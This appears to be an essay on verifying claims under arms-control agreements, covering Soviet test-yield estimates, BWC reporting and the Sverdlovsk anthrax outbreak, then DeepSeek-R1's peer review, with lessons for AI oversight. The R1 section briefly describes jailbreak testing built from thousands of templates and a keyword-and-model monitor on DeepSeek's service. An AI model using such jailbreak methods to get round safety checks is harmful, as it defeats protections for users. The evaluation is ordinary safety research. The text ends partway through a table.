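Suppose the Soviet Union tests a weapon of exactly 150 kilotons, which is legal. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is

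m = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082

An analyst who treats the explosion as if it had happened in Nevada would then calculate

log₁₀ Y = (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669

which gives a yield of about 467 kilotons, or 3.1 times the true figure.

In 1976 the US Air Force, which ran the American monitoring network, began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for bias. But the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, so it recommended only about half the correction the data indicated.

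In the example above, the full correction at 150 kilotons is 0.40 magnitude units. An analyst who applied only half of it would still estimate the legal test at about 265 kilotons, and any Soviet test above about 81 kilotons would appear to break the treaty. The government classified the constants it used, so these figures only illustrate the effect. The panel's caution made the United States less likely to miss a violation but more likely to accuse a country that was complying.

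### The charge of cheating

From the early 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated the limit. By then scientists outside the government could check this accusation themselves. Evernden and Marsh (1987) pointed out in *Physics Today* that the United States had published the yields of enough of its own tests for anyone to work out the Nevada formula accurately, and they explained the bias to a general scientific audience.

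The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the congressional study that van der Vink directed, reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best yield estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above 150 kilotons. Such results are expected when a country tests near the limit but complies with it, because random error will push about half the estimates for a 150-kiloton test above 150. The study concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with the treaty. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to favour Moscow, was among the first to reach that conclusion.

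Livermore's Milo Nordyke reported that result to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 26 February 1987. Robert Barker of the Defense Department gave the committee a much more alarming assessment the same day. He said the "factor of two" uncertainty in official estimates meant that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine object that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit. A country planning to cheat could not know in advance whether its test would be overestimated or underestimated.

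On the same assumptions, a single 200-kiloton test has about a 21% chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, but the chance of this happening five times in a row is about 1 in 2,600.

Seismologists can also reduce random error by combining methods. If each of n independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√n)

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Suitable extra methods existed, using waves that travel along the Earth's surface or through its crust, but official estimates did not yet include them.

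Only calibration, not repetition or averaging, removes a bias that affects every measurement in the same direction. AI evaluators face a similar problem if they have developed their methods on their own country's models. Those methods might consistently draw out less of what a foreign model can do, and repeating the test would make the result look more precise without correcting the error.

The administration did not accept the study's conclusions. In June 1988 the director of its arms control agency, William Burns, told a House committee that the evidence as a whole had strengthened the finding of likely violations. When the committee asked him to explain, he treated uncertainty as evidence of guilt, saying that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and "that is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". Administration witnesses also called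 the congressional study flawed, but they gave no technical evidence for this at the hearing or when the committee later asked for it. The committee's chairman complained about this in an unusual foreword to the published hearing.

The administration's one good argument was that the treaty's planned data exchange included no independent check on the yields each side would declare. If the Soviet Union had understated the yields of its calibration tests, American estimates based on those figures would have been too low for every later test. The congressional study acknowledged that many experts doubted the value of the data for this reason.

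### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Private scientists reached the Soviet test site before the US government did. On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the main purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The group also wanted better yield estimates.

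A team from three American universities established the first station on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. On the same day, the Soviet leadership instructed the foreign ministry, in *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), to tell the Americans that the Soviet government supported the scientists' agreement. One of the American scientists, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, strongly suspected that the Soviet side had more than scientific reasons but thought the experiments would be valuable anyway.

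The instruments had no nuclear tests to record at first, because Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing in August 1985 and did not resume it until February 1987. In September 1987 Soviet and American scientists set off three chemical explosions of 9 to 20 tons in Kazakhstan. The Office of Technology Assessment printed a recording, made 255 kilometres away, of one explosion of about 10 tons. The signal is clear even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at about the same time. Such experiments showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves, but the explosions were thousands of times smaller than a 150-kiloton test, so they could not directly establish the size of one.

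In 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, although Barker complained that year that seismologists had "no hard data" from the country. In 1988, the administration told the House committee that comparing seismic stations on Soviet soil with its preferred instrument would serve no practical purpose.

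### The Joint Verification Experiment

That instrument was called CORRTEX. Engineers drilled a second hole about ten metres from the one that held the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable and progressively shortened it. Electronic equipment on the surface measured the remaining length over a few thousandths of a second, which gave the speed of the shock wave. Analysts calculated the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

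The administration expected the result to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons. This accuracy depended on knowing the rock and the position of the equipment precisely. A one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the point where the cable was being crushed could change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. The congressional study concluded that seismic methods could be about as accurate once the test site had been calibrated. Seismic methods would also not require foreigners to work beside a bomb at every test, which bears on the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

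At their Washington summit in December 1987, the US and Soviet governments agreed to try the methods side by side. According to a White House statement of 17 August 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988), each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site, and scientists from both countries would be there to measure it. The Nevada explosion took place that day and the Semipalatinsk explosion on 14 September.

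According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, the Nevada test cost $25 million and its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment. The access was remarkable for the time. American military transport aircraft flew across the Soviet Union, and the Soviet hosts let the visitors bring their own rig to drill the hole at Semipalatinsk. One participant, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, remembered the two teams building trust step by step.

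The Nevada result was awkward for the Americans. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismic stations, the kind of instrument American officials had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty. It may well have complied, because an instrument accurate to a factor of 1.3 could read 163 kilotons when the true yield was 140. But the administration had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

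After the second explosion, the White House said in a statement, also held at the Reagan Library, that the experiments had demonstrated the effectiveness of CORRTEX, "our preferred method". Outsiders could not properly judge this claim because the US government kept the relevant yields secret. The Soviet Union had provided six figures as part of the wider exchange, one for the Semipalatinsk explosion and five for earlier tests. An NRDC scientist testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him Moscow was willing to publish them. The NRDC sued for their release, and the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

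In 1989 Soviet scientists published an article in *Atomnaya Energiya* on 96 past explosions at Semipalatinsk that included a set of yields. A seismic array in Norway had already recorded crustal waves from four of the more recent explosions, and the readings matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. Ringdal (1989) found much more scatter in the P-wave magnitudes of the same four explosions. The bias differed by 0.13 magnitude units between two parts of the test site, which partly explains the scatter. That difference was enough to change an estimated yield by a factor of about 1.5, so even a single calibration for the whole site would have been too coarse.

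The new figures barely changed what outside seismologists already thought. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* ran a calculation with and without the Soviet figures and found very little difference. Because its curve combined explosions from several parts of the world, corrected for earlier estimates of the bias, the comparison tested whether the Soviet figures were honest. If the Soviet authors had halved every yield, their explosions would still have formed a neat line, but about 0.24 magnitude units too high. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020), a later reanalysis, also found a very good fit with yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

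Publication worked here because the readers already held records that the Soviet Union could not alter. Outsiders can similarly check a developer's published benchmark scores for an open-weight model by running the model themselves. When a developer describes its internal safety tests, outsiders have to take its word, much as the Soviet delegation asked Latter to do in 1960.

### Ratification, and how much of it was due to science

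In February 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration softened the accusation, saying only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The two governments completed new verification rules, including on-site measurement. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, and it entered into force on 11 December.

*Sovetsko-amerikanskii proekt*, a Russian history of the monitoring project by Amramina and Pilipenko, credits the scientists with restarting stalled negotiations and achieving what politicians could not. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives a large role to the official experiment, which let the two sides compare methods and then agree on the rules. Both accounts have some merit. The published work on bias made the charge of cheating hard to defend, and the experiment showed that foreign teams could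 work at a nuclear test site without serious trouble.

The timing suggests that politics mattered more. American officials had known about the bias since 1977, yet the accusations continued for more than a decade. The main change in that period was in Soviet policy. Under Gorbachev the Soviet Union stopped testing for 18 months, admitted American instruments and then American weapons scientists, and published yields it had kept secret for years. Seismologists had long wanted such access.

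American politics influenced the choice of method. CORRTEX works only if the tester announces the explosion and lets inspectors prepare for it, so it cannot detect a secret test or help police a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed such a ban, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government regarded these limitations "as virtues" because time spent on CORRTEX would delay further restrictions. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow accepted CORRTEX because it did not want to offend Washington while they were negotiating larger cuts in nuclear and conventional forces.

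The private data may have persuaded American officials too. By 1990 they had the six secret Soviet yields and their own measurement from Semipalatinsk, but nobody outside the government could tell how much difference these made. Ratification also meant giving up fairly little by then. Both countries had observed the limit for 14 years. The United States had tested its new high-yield warheads just before the limit took effect, and assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. More accurate missiles had since reduced the need for very large explosions.

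The seismic stations proved useful beyond the treaty. In 1988, an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy to build on the NRDC's work. By 1993 they were expanding a network planned to have about 20 stations across the former Soviet Union, and a comparable number in the United States sent data to Russia. Unlike CORRTEX, these stations could help detect unannounced tests.

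## The Biological Weapons Convention: publication as an official confidence-building measure

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 member states. The test ban treaty eventually got inspectors and instruments, but the BWC has neither. No international organisation implements it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit has four staff positions. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that state or ask for an investigation by the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

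In 1986, the convention's members agreed to exchange information every year in place of inspections. One of the measures they chose was to encourage scientific publication, a rare case of governments adopting publication as an official way to reassure each other.

### The forms

The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) gives the original wording of the measures, which aimed to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Under measure A, governments would exchange data on their highest-security laboratories, and under measure B they would report unusual outbreaks of disease. Measure C was to encourage researchers to publish work related to the convention in journals available to other members. Measure D was to promote contact between scientists, including joint research.

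In 1991 the members added biological defence programmes to form A and created new forms for legislation (E), past weapons and defence programmes since 1946 (F), and vaccine factories (G).

Governments use Form C, "Encouragement of publication of results", to describe their publication policies, and they need not list any papers. The form's text, reprinted in the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), recommends that basic research "should generally be unclassified", and that applied research should be too where this does not harm national or commercial interests. The guide's model answer, adapted from a Danish report, consists of one sentence on policy and two publications. A reader of such a form cannot tell how much of a laboratory's findings have been published.

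The convention's members deleted Form D in 2011. The European Union's *Enhancement of the Confidence-Building Measure (CBM) Process* (2006) had suggested letting governments report past seminars as well as planned ones, which would have made the form easier to complete.

### Who reports, and who reads the reports

Between 2000 and 2005, only 33 to 46 of about 155 members reported each year. The number has since risen to a record 113 in 2024, and 108 members had reported by 12 September 2025. In August 2025, Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that 35 members had never reported, down from 62 in 2020 (United Nations, 2025).

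Low participation matters less between the major powers. Russia, China and the United States all reported every year from 2000 to 2005, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has done so since 1989. Rivals need to know whether the reports are true and complete, but the convention has no procedure for checking this. Feakes reminded the members that the reports are not "a substitute for verification".

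Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, for *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024). Many were concerned about inaccurate or missing information in governments' reports. Some thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything not already available elsewhere. Mistakes are common too, because officials disagree about what counts as biological defence or do not know which laboratories to ask. The form for laboratories is too narrow because it focuses on those with the highest level of containment, and much dangerous research does not require that level.

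Some reports are hard to interpret. The European Union's study found that some governments ticked "nothing to declare" and then filled in the form anyway. Others said they had both "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare".

Few people seem to read the reports closely. At a workshop in 2024, the support unit surveyed about 60 of the officials who prepare them. Only 7%, or about four people, regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 29% never did. Intelligence agencies may read them more carefully, so the survey probably understates the attention that a suspected rival's reports get. Outsiders can't do much of the reading instead, because in 2025 about 65% of the reporting governments let only other members see their reports.

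### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly maintained and expanded its own programme for decades, according to Infection Control Today, a trade magazine. The Soviet programme was therefore still running when Moscow and the other members agreed to the reporting measures in 1986.

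Soviet anthrax research also had a genuine peaceful side. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes how a state institute began developing a live vaccine in 1935 and tested it on more than two million farm animals. The government licensed it for wide use in people in 1953. The institute also made the vaccine strains resistant to antibiotics, so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and antibiotics at the same time. The history suggests that Soviet scientists could have given weapons strains the same resistance. A government with both peaceful and weapons programs can publish accurate vaccine research, and even show visitors a working vaccine laboratory, without revealing anything about its weapons.

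In April and May 1979, people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), then a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The city contained a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. The fullest investigation of the outbreak is *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, by Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (*Science*, 1994).

Western newspapers reported the epidemic early in 1980. American agencies concluded that the victims had inhaled spores from the military facility. Later that year, Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals reported instead that anthrax had broken out among livestock south of the city and that people had caught it by eating contaminated meat or touching sick animals.

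Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had asked to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. When he tried again in 1986, Soviet officials invited him to Moscow instead, to meet four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. In 1988 two of them came to the United States and presented the official account to government and private specialists. They reported 96 cases. Of these, 79 were intestinal, with 64 deaths, and 17 were skin infections, none fatal.

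Meselson and three of his future co-authors took part in the American meetings. They left thinking the doctors' case was plausible but needed more evidence about the patients and autopsies.

A good deal of evidence supported the account. Anthrax had circulated among the region's animals since before 1917, and livestock had died of it that spring. The authorities had put up posters warning about uninspected meat, and had seized and burned it at checkpoints. The timing also seemed to fit, because people had kept falling ill for about six weeks. Researchers had estimated, from very limited data, that inhaled anthrax took two to six days to cause symptoms. If they were right, nearly all the victims of a single cloud of spores would have fallen ill within a week, while contaminated meat could have stayed in circulation much longer.

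Sending the doctors was weak evidence that the government was innocent, because a government hiding an accident had as much reason to send them.

### How the investigators traced the spores

From 1990, Russian newspapers interviewed Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the official account. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been working on a better vaccine in 1979 and knew of no escape. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. The chairman of Yeltsin's own disarmament committee then publicly doubted this, so the matter remained unsettled.

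Autopsies provided firmer evidence. Russian pathologists had examined the victims in 1979, and notes on 42 of the autopsies survived. Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that the findings showed people had died from inhaling spores. That counted heavily against the contaminated-meat explanation, but it did not show where the spores had come from.

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Local medical officials said the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team put together its own records from what was left. The Russian government had drawn up a list of 68 dead, based on KGB files, to compensate their families. The team compared this list with gravestones, the pathologists' notes and surviving hospital lists, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on it, as well as nine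 survivors or their families.

The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed the interviews to establish where each person had been before falling ill. The team knew where 66 patients had lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven had probably been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it.

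Five military reservists among the patients helped to establish the date of exposure. They lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening, so they probably inhaled the spores during the day that week. The earliest known onset of illness was on 4 April.

The investigators then checked wind records from the city's airport. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from about four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of reports showed a wind from that direction. The team obtained these readings from an archive in Colorado, where, like the seismic records in the test ban dispute, they were beyond Soviet control.

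The livestock deaths fitted the same pattern. Soviet articles and local documents named six villages where animals had died of anthrax, and all six lay along a continuation of the strip, up to 50 kilometres from Compound 19. In Abramovo, the village with the most detailed records, the first sheep died on 5 April. Residents said no people had caught the disease. The animals blamed in the official account were probably victims of the same cloud, and some of the evidence for this had been in print since 1980.

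Meselson and colleagues also calculated whether a cloud released at Compound 19 would have spread in this way. In the standard model of a drifting plume, the dosage D at ground level along its centre line is

D = Q / (π u σ_y σ_z) × exp(−H² / 2σ_z²)

Q is the number of spores released, u is the wind speed and H is the height of the release. The terms σ_y and σ_z describe how far the cloud has spread sideways and vertically. Multiplying D by a person's breathing rate gives the number of spores they inhale.

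The team assumed a wind of five metres per second and a release ten metres above the ground. At a ceramics works about 2.8 kilometres downwind, standard formulas for such weather give a spread of about 198 metres sideways and 74 metres vertically. Someone doing light work there would have inhaled about two of every billion spores released.

About 2% of the workers in the factory's pipe shop died. To estimate the dose, the team assumed that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them, and that people vary in susceptibility as much as monkeys do. The most susceptible 2% lie 2.05 standard deviations below the average, and each tenfold reduction in dose corresponds to 0.7 standard deviations, so

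log₁₀ dose = log₁₀ 8,000 − 2.05 / 0.7 = 0.97

which is about nine spores. For each worker to inhale nine, the facility would have had to release about four billion, weighing a few milligrams. Different assumptions about susceptibility raise the estimate 150-fold, to nearly a gram. The amount is therefore very uncertain, but the place and date do not depend on it.

The calculation also answered an objection from the Russian press that a leak at Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the facility. A cloud thins as it drifts, but it also widens and reaches more people. Between 0.3 and 3 kilometres downwind, the calculated dosage at the cloud's centre falls by a factor of 40, but the total dosage across its width falls by only a factor of 4.

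The six weeks of illness were consistent with experiments on monkeys, which had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease. The team could not explain why it had found no patient younger than 24. Contaminated meat does not obviously explain that either, since children eat meat too.

The paper established where the spores came from but not what the facility was doing with them. The Los Angeles Times (1994) noted that American officials had accused the facility of mass-producing anthrax. Later accounts, including one by the former Soviet weapons scientist Ken Alibek, describe a plant that produced spores and had a faulty air filter. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it, so the machines ran for several hours without one.

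Geneticists later recovered anthrax DNA from the preserved tissue of two victims. Paul Keim, who led the study, told the journalist Miller that the anthrax was "an ordinary strain", similar to those that Soviet and Chinese scientists had used for vaccines. An ordinary strain can also be made into a weapon, so the finding does not show what the anthrax was for.

### Why the false account lasted

Sverdlovsk shows that a false account can be published when its author controls the evidence, and that independent data and access can later expose it. The journals printed the official explanation in 1980, but their readers could not examine the patients, the autopsies or the hospital files. In 1988, American specialists questioned the doctors directly, but this did not solve the problem, and some found the official account more believable afterwards.

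Independent data alone would not have been enough either. The weather readings had existed since 1979, but investigators could use them to identify the day only once they knew where the victims had been, which meant going door to door in Sverdlovsk. They received permission 13 years after the outbreak, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

A company that reports an accident in its own AI systems has similar control over the evidence because it holds the logs. Companies also control the evidence behind their risk reports.

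### The case for reporting anyway

The experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed generally thought that the convention's reports did some good by reducing uncertainty about what other countries were doing. Several delegations said that preparing a report had taught them about laboratories in their own countries and put them in touch with the people in charge. Supporters of the reports do not expect them to catch a country determined to cheat.

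A government's annual reports on its laboratories also give readers a baseline to compare with later reports, satellite pictures and what its own scientists publish. If the government lies, it has to keep the lie consistent with all of these. The false account in the Soviet journal articles, for example, included details that investigators could check, which a flat denial would not have done.

Personal contacts mattered at Sverdlovsk too. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four doctors Meselson met in Moscow, had treated victims in intensive care and later co-authored the *Science* paper. Meselson had pursued these contacts himself, outside the official measures, but they were the kind that form D was supposed to encourage, so the form's deletion looks like a loss.

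Governments sometimes report embarrassing facts. After foot-and-mouth disease broke out on English farms in 2007, affecting 238 animals at eight premises, Britain gave the suspected source on form B as "Laboratory escape". The Soviet government avoided this kind of admission for years, but Britain's was much easier to make because the disease had harmed no people and had no connection with weapons.

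These benefits depend on someone reading the reports and asking about the gaps. In the support unit's survey, 77% of the officials saw value in discussing reports collectively. Some of the experts Shearer and colleagues interviewed wanted a way to follow up on questions, but they warned that follow-up could feel like an accusation and discourage governments from reporting. AI developers' publications might receive closer scrutiny, because developers have commercial reasons to study their rivals.

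Members also disagree about whether voluntary openness helps or delays stronger checks. CBW Events (2025), which publishes Richard Guthrie's reports from the meetings, reports that some governments see voluntary openness as a distraction from formal verification, while others see it as a way to test ideas for verification. The convention's history partly supports both views. Disappointment with the early confidence-building reports helped prompt negotiations in the 1990s on a binding agreement with verification. When those talks collapsed in 2001, members turned back to the confidence-building reports, largely because they had few other options.

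A new working group has been discussing both subjects since 2023. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a result. Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that delegates had agreed on about 90% of the draft text by the second day of the August session. The United States had questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and Russia was pressing for its proposal on overseas military laboratories. Several experts in Shearer and colleagues' study had described Russia's plan to add such laboratories to the yearly reports as politically motivated. The August session ended with only a procedural report. The group's last scheduled session is due to open on 7 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

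## DeepSeek-R1 in Nature: peer review of a Chinese frontier model

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments encourage their scientists to publish, but the convention has no procedure for questioning what they report. Peer review includes such questioning, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek put its best-known AI model through it.

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025 and posted an unreviewed preprint about it. US share prices fell sharply, partly because the company seemed to have matched a leading American model at low cost. DeepSeek submitted the paper to *Nature* on 14 February, and eight reviewers commented over several rounds, according to the *South China Morning Post*'s *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). *Nature* published the paper on 17 September, along with a long supplement and DeepSeek's exchanges with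 the referees. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a *Nature* news story.

Nature published the R1 paper eight months after the model's release, too late for the review to protect anyone from a dangerous model. By then, people had downloaded R1 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face 10.9 million times, and DeepSeek could not have recalled those copies if the referees had found something alarming. A rival can still learn about a developer from a late review, for example whether the developer's earlier claims hold up under questioning.

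### The claim about reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's main scientific claim, set out in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), is that a language model can learn to solve hard problems by trial and error, without human-written solutions to imitate. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a general model with 671 billion parameters, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The training program then calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

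A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has A = +1.73 and each wrong one has A = −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

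Subbarao Kambhampati, an Arizona State University computer scientist who refereed the paper, discusses this weakness in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The method works only if the base model already guesses correctly some of the time, so R1's performance depends partly on V3-Base and the data it was trained on.

The first result, which DeepSeek called R1-Zero, was good at mathematics but mixed Chinese and English in its answers. The company then built R1 with extra stages of training, including worked examples and a reward for keeping to one language. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, and OpenAI's o1 solved 79.2%. DeepSeek took the o1 figure from OpenAI's own reports because, it said, the model was hard to access from mainland China, so its most prominent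 comparison relied on OpenAI having reported the score honestly.

### Had the model seen the test questions?

Contamination was a worry because V3-Base was trained on a large part of the web, which contains many competition problems. DeepSeek says it removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. For the later stages of training, DeepSeek took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023.

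DeepSeek admits in the supplement that this filter misses paraphrases. If a web forum post rewords a competition problem so that no run of ten words matches the original, the post stays in the training data. DeepSeek accepts that scores on benchmarks released before 2024 may be inflated.

The 2025 AIME gives better evidence than older tests because it took place in February, after DeepSeek had released the weights, so R1 could not have trained on its questions. R1 solved about 75% of them and o1 solved 80%. DeepSeek could not have included this result in the January preprint. Anyone who had downloaded the January weights could repeat the test without the company's help.

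R1's score fell by less than five percentage points between the two years' tests, so memorised answers are very unlikely to explain most of its performance. But the test is too small to rule out milder contamination, because the 2025 score is out of 15 and each question is worth nearly seven percentage points. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty.

Kambhampati objects, more basically, that no fixed set of problems can show whether a model reasons its way to an answer or remembers one. DeepSeek had found that words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in the model's working during training, and took this as a sign of growing reflection. But Kambhampati points out that the training rewards every word in a successful answer, including detours and dead ends, so the text need not describe how the model found the answer. In response to the referees, DeepSeek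 toned down its descriptions of the model as humanlike. Kambhampati was still criticising such descriptions after publication, so his part in the review was not an endorsement of everything in the paper.

### Text from OpenAI's models

In January 2025, media outlets reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. Governments later took up the dispute.

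DeepSeek's own experiments show why the suspicion was reasonable, since a lab can evidently save a great deal of work by copying a stronger model. The company trained a smaller model with 32 billion parameters in two ways. The model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when trained on R1's answers instead.

In their exchanges with the referees, DeepSeek's researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement, however, they acknowledge that the ordinary web pages and e-books used to train V3-Base included some pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company says it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of that training.

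DeepSeek also reports applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that could not have picked up o1's style of reasoning from the web because it was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1. The reinforcement-trained version solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard version, which was trained to follow instructions. On the 2025 exam, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

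This is good evidence that the method works without help from o1, but it does not establish what R1, a much larger and more capable model, was trained on. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told a *Nature* reporter that he could not be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought other labs' replication attempts showed that DeepSeek probably did not need to use them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the company's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

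A referee would have needed the training data to settle the matter, and DeepSeek did not publish it. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the supplement's statement that V3-Base learned "exclusively" from web pages and e-books, and a company statement that DeepSeek licenses proprietary datasets from outside suppliers. Both could be true, since the e-books may have been licensed or the company may have used the licensed data for different models or stages of training. An outsider cannot tell whether they are without the data or the contracts.

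### The $294,000 training cost

The supplement gave the cost of training R1 for the first time, as $294,000. This is the sum of three items, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating worked examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

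A referee could check that these figures agree with the rest of the supplement. DeepSeek says it trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours and R1 on the same number for about 80 hours. That comes to 101,376 and 40,960 chip-hours, which matches the table. But DeepSeek supplied both sets of numbers, so their agreement rules out little beyond a careless error.

The figure is also easy to misread. Scientific American said in its subheading that the company had made the model for $300,000, but the article adds about $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek's table leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which ran on different chips. A fair total would be more than 20 times the $300,000 figure, though below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost.

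American policymakers had reason to care about this number because the United States had banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023. A very low cost would suggest that a Chinese lab could do well with few restricted chips. DeepSeek therefore had a motive to make its spending look small. Confirming the total would have required its computing records or invoices.

### The safety report

The published version contained DeepSeek's first detailed account of R1's risks. At least part of it dates from the review period, since DeepSeek collected some of the comparison scores in April 2025, two months after submitting the paper.

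DeepSeek tested R1 both alone, which is the form people download, and with the "risk control system" that the company runs on its own service. This system compares each user's message with a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to another model, DeepSeek-V3, for review under 11 written standards. It can then withdraw the answer.

The first of three main sets of tests consisted of six public benchmarks covering such things as dangerous advice, social bias and needless refusals. DeepSeek took the scores for four of the benchmarks from HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford, and produced the scores for the other two itself.

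For the second, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions on each of 28 sensitive topics, in both Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek says these grades matched human judgments more than 95% of the time in a sample. GPT-4o was a slightly awkward choice of grader because it was also one of the models being tested.

The third set measured jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's safety training. DeepSeek combined the same questions with instructions drawn at random from 2,232 jailbreak templates.

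The results below are percentages. A higher benchmark score is better, and a lower share of unsafe answers is better.

| Model | Public benchmarks, average score | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Refusals, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
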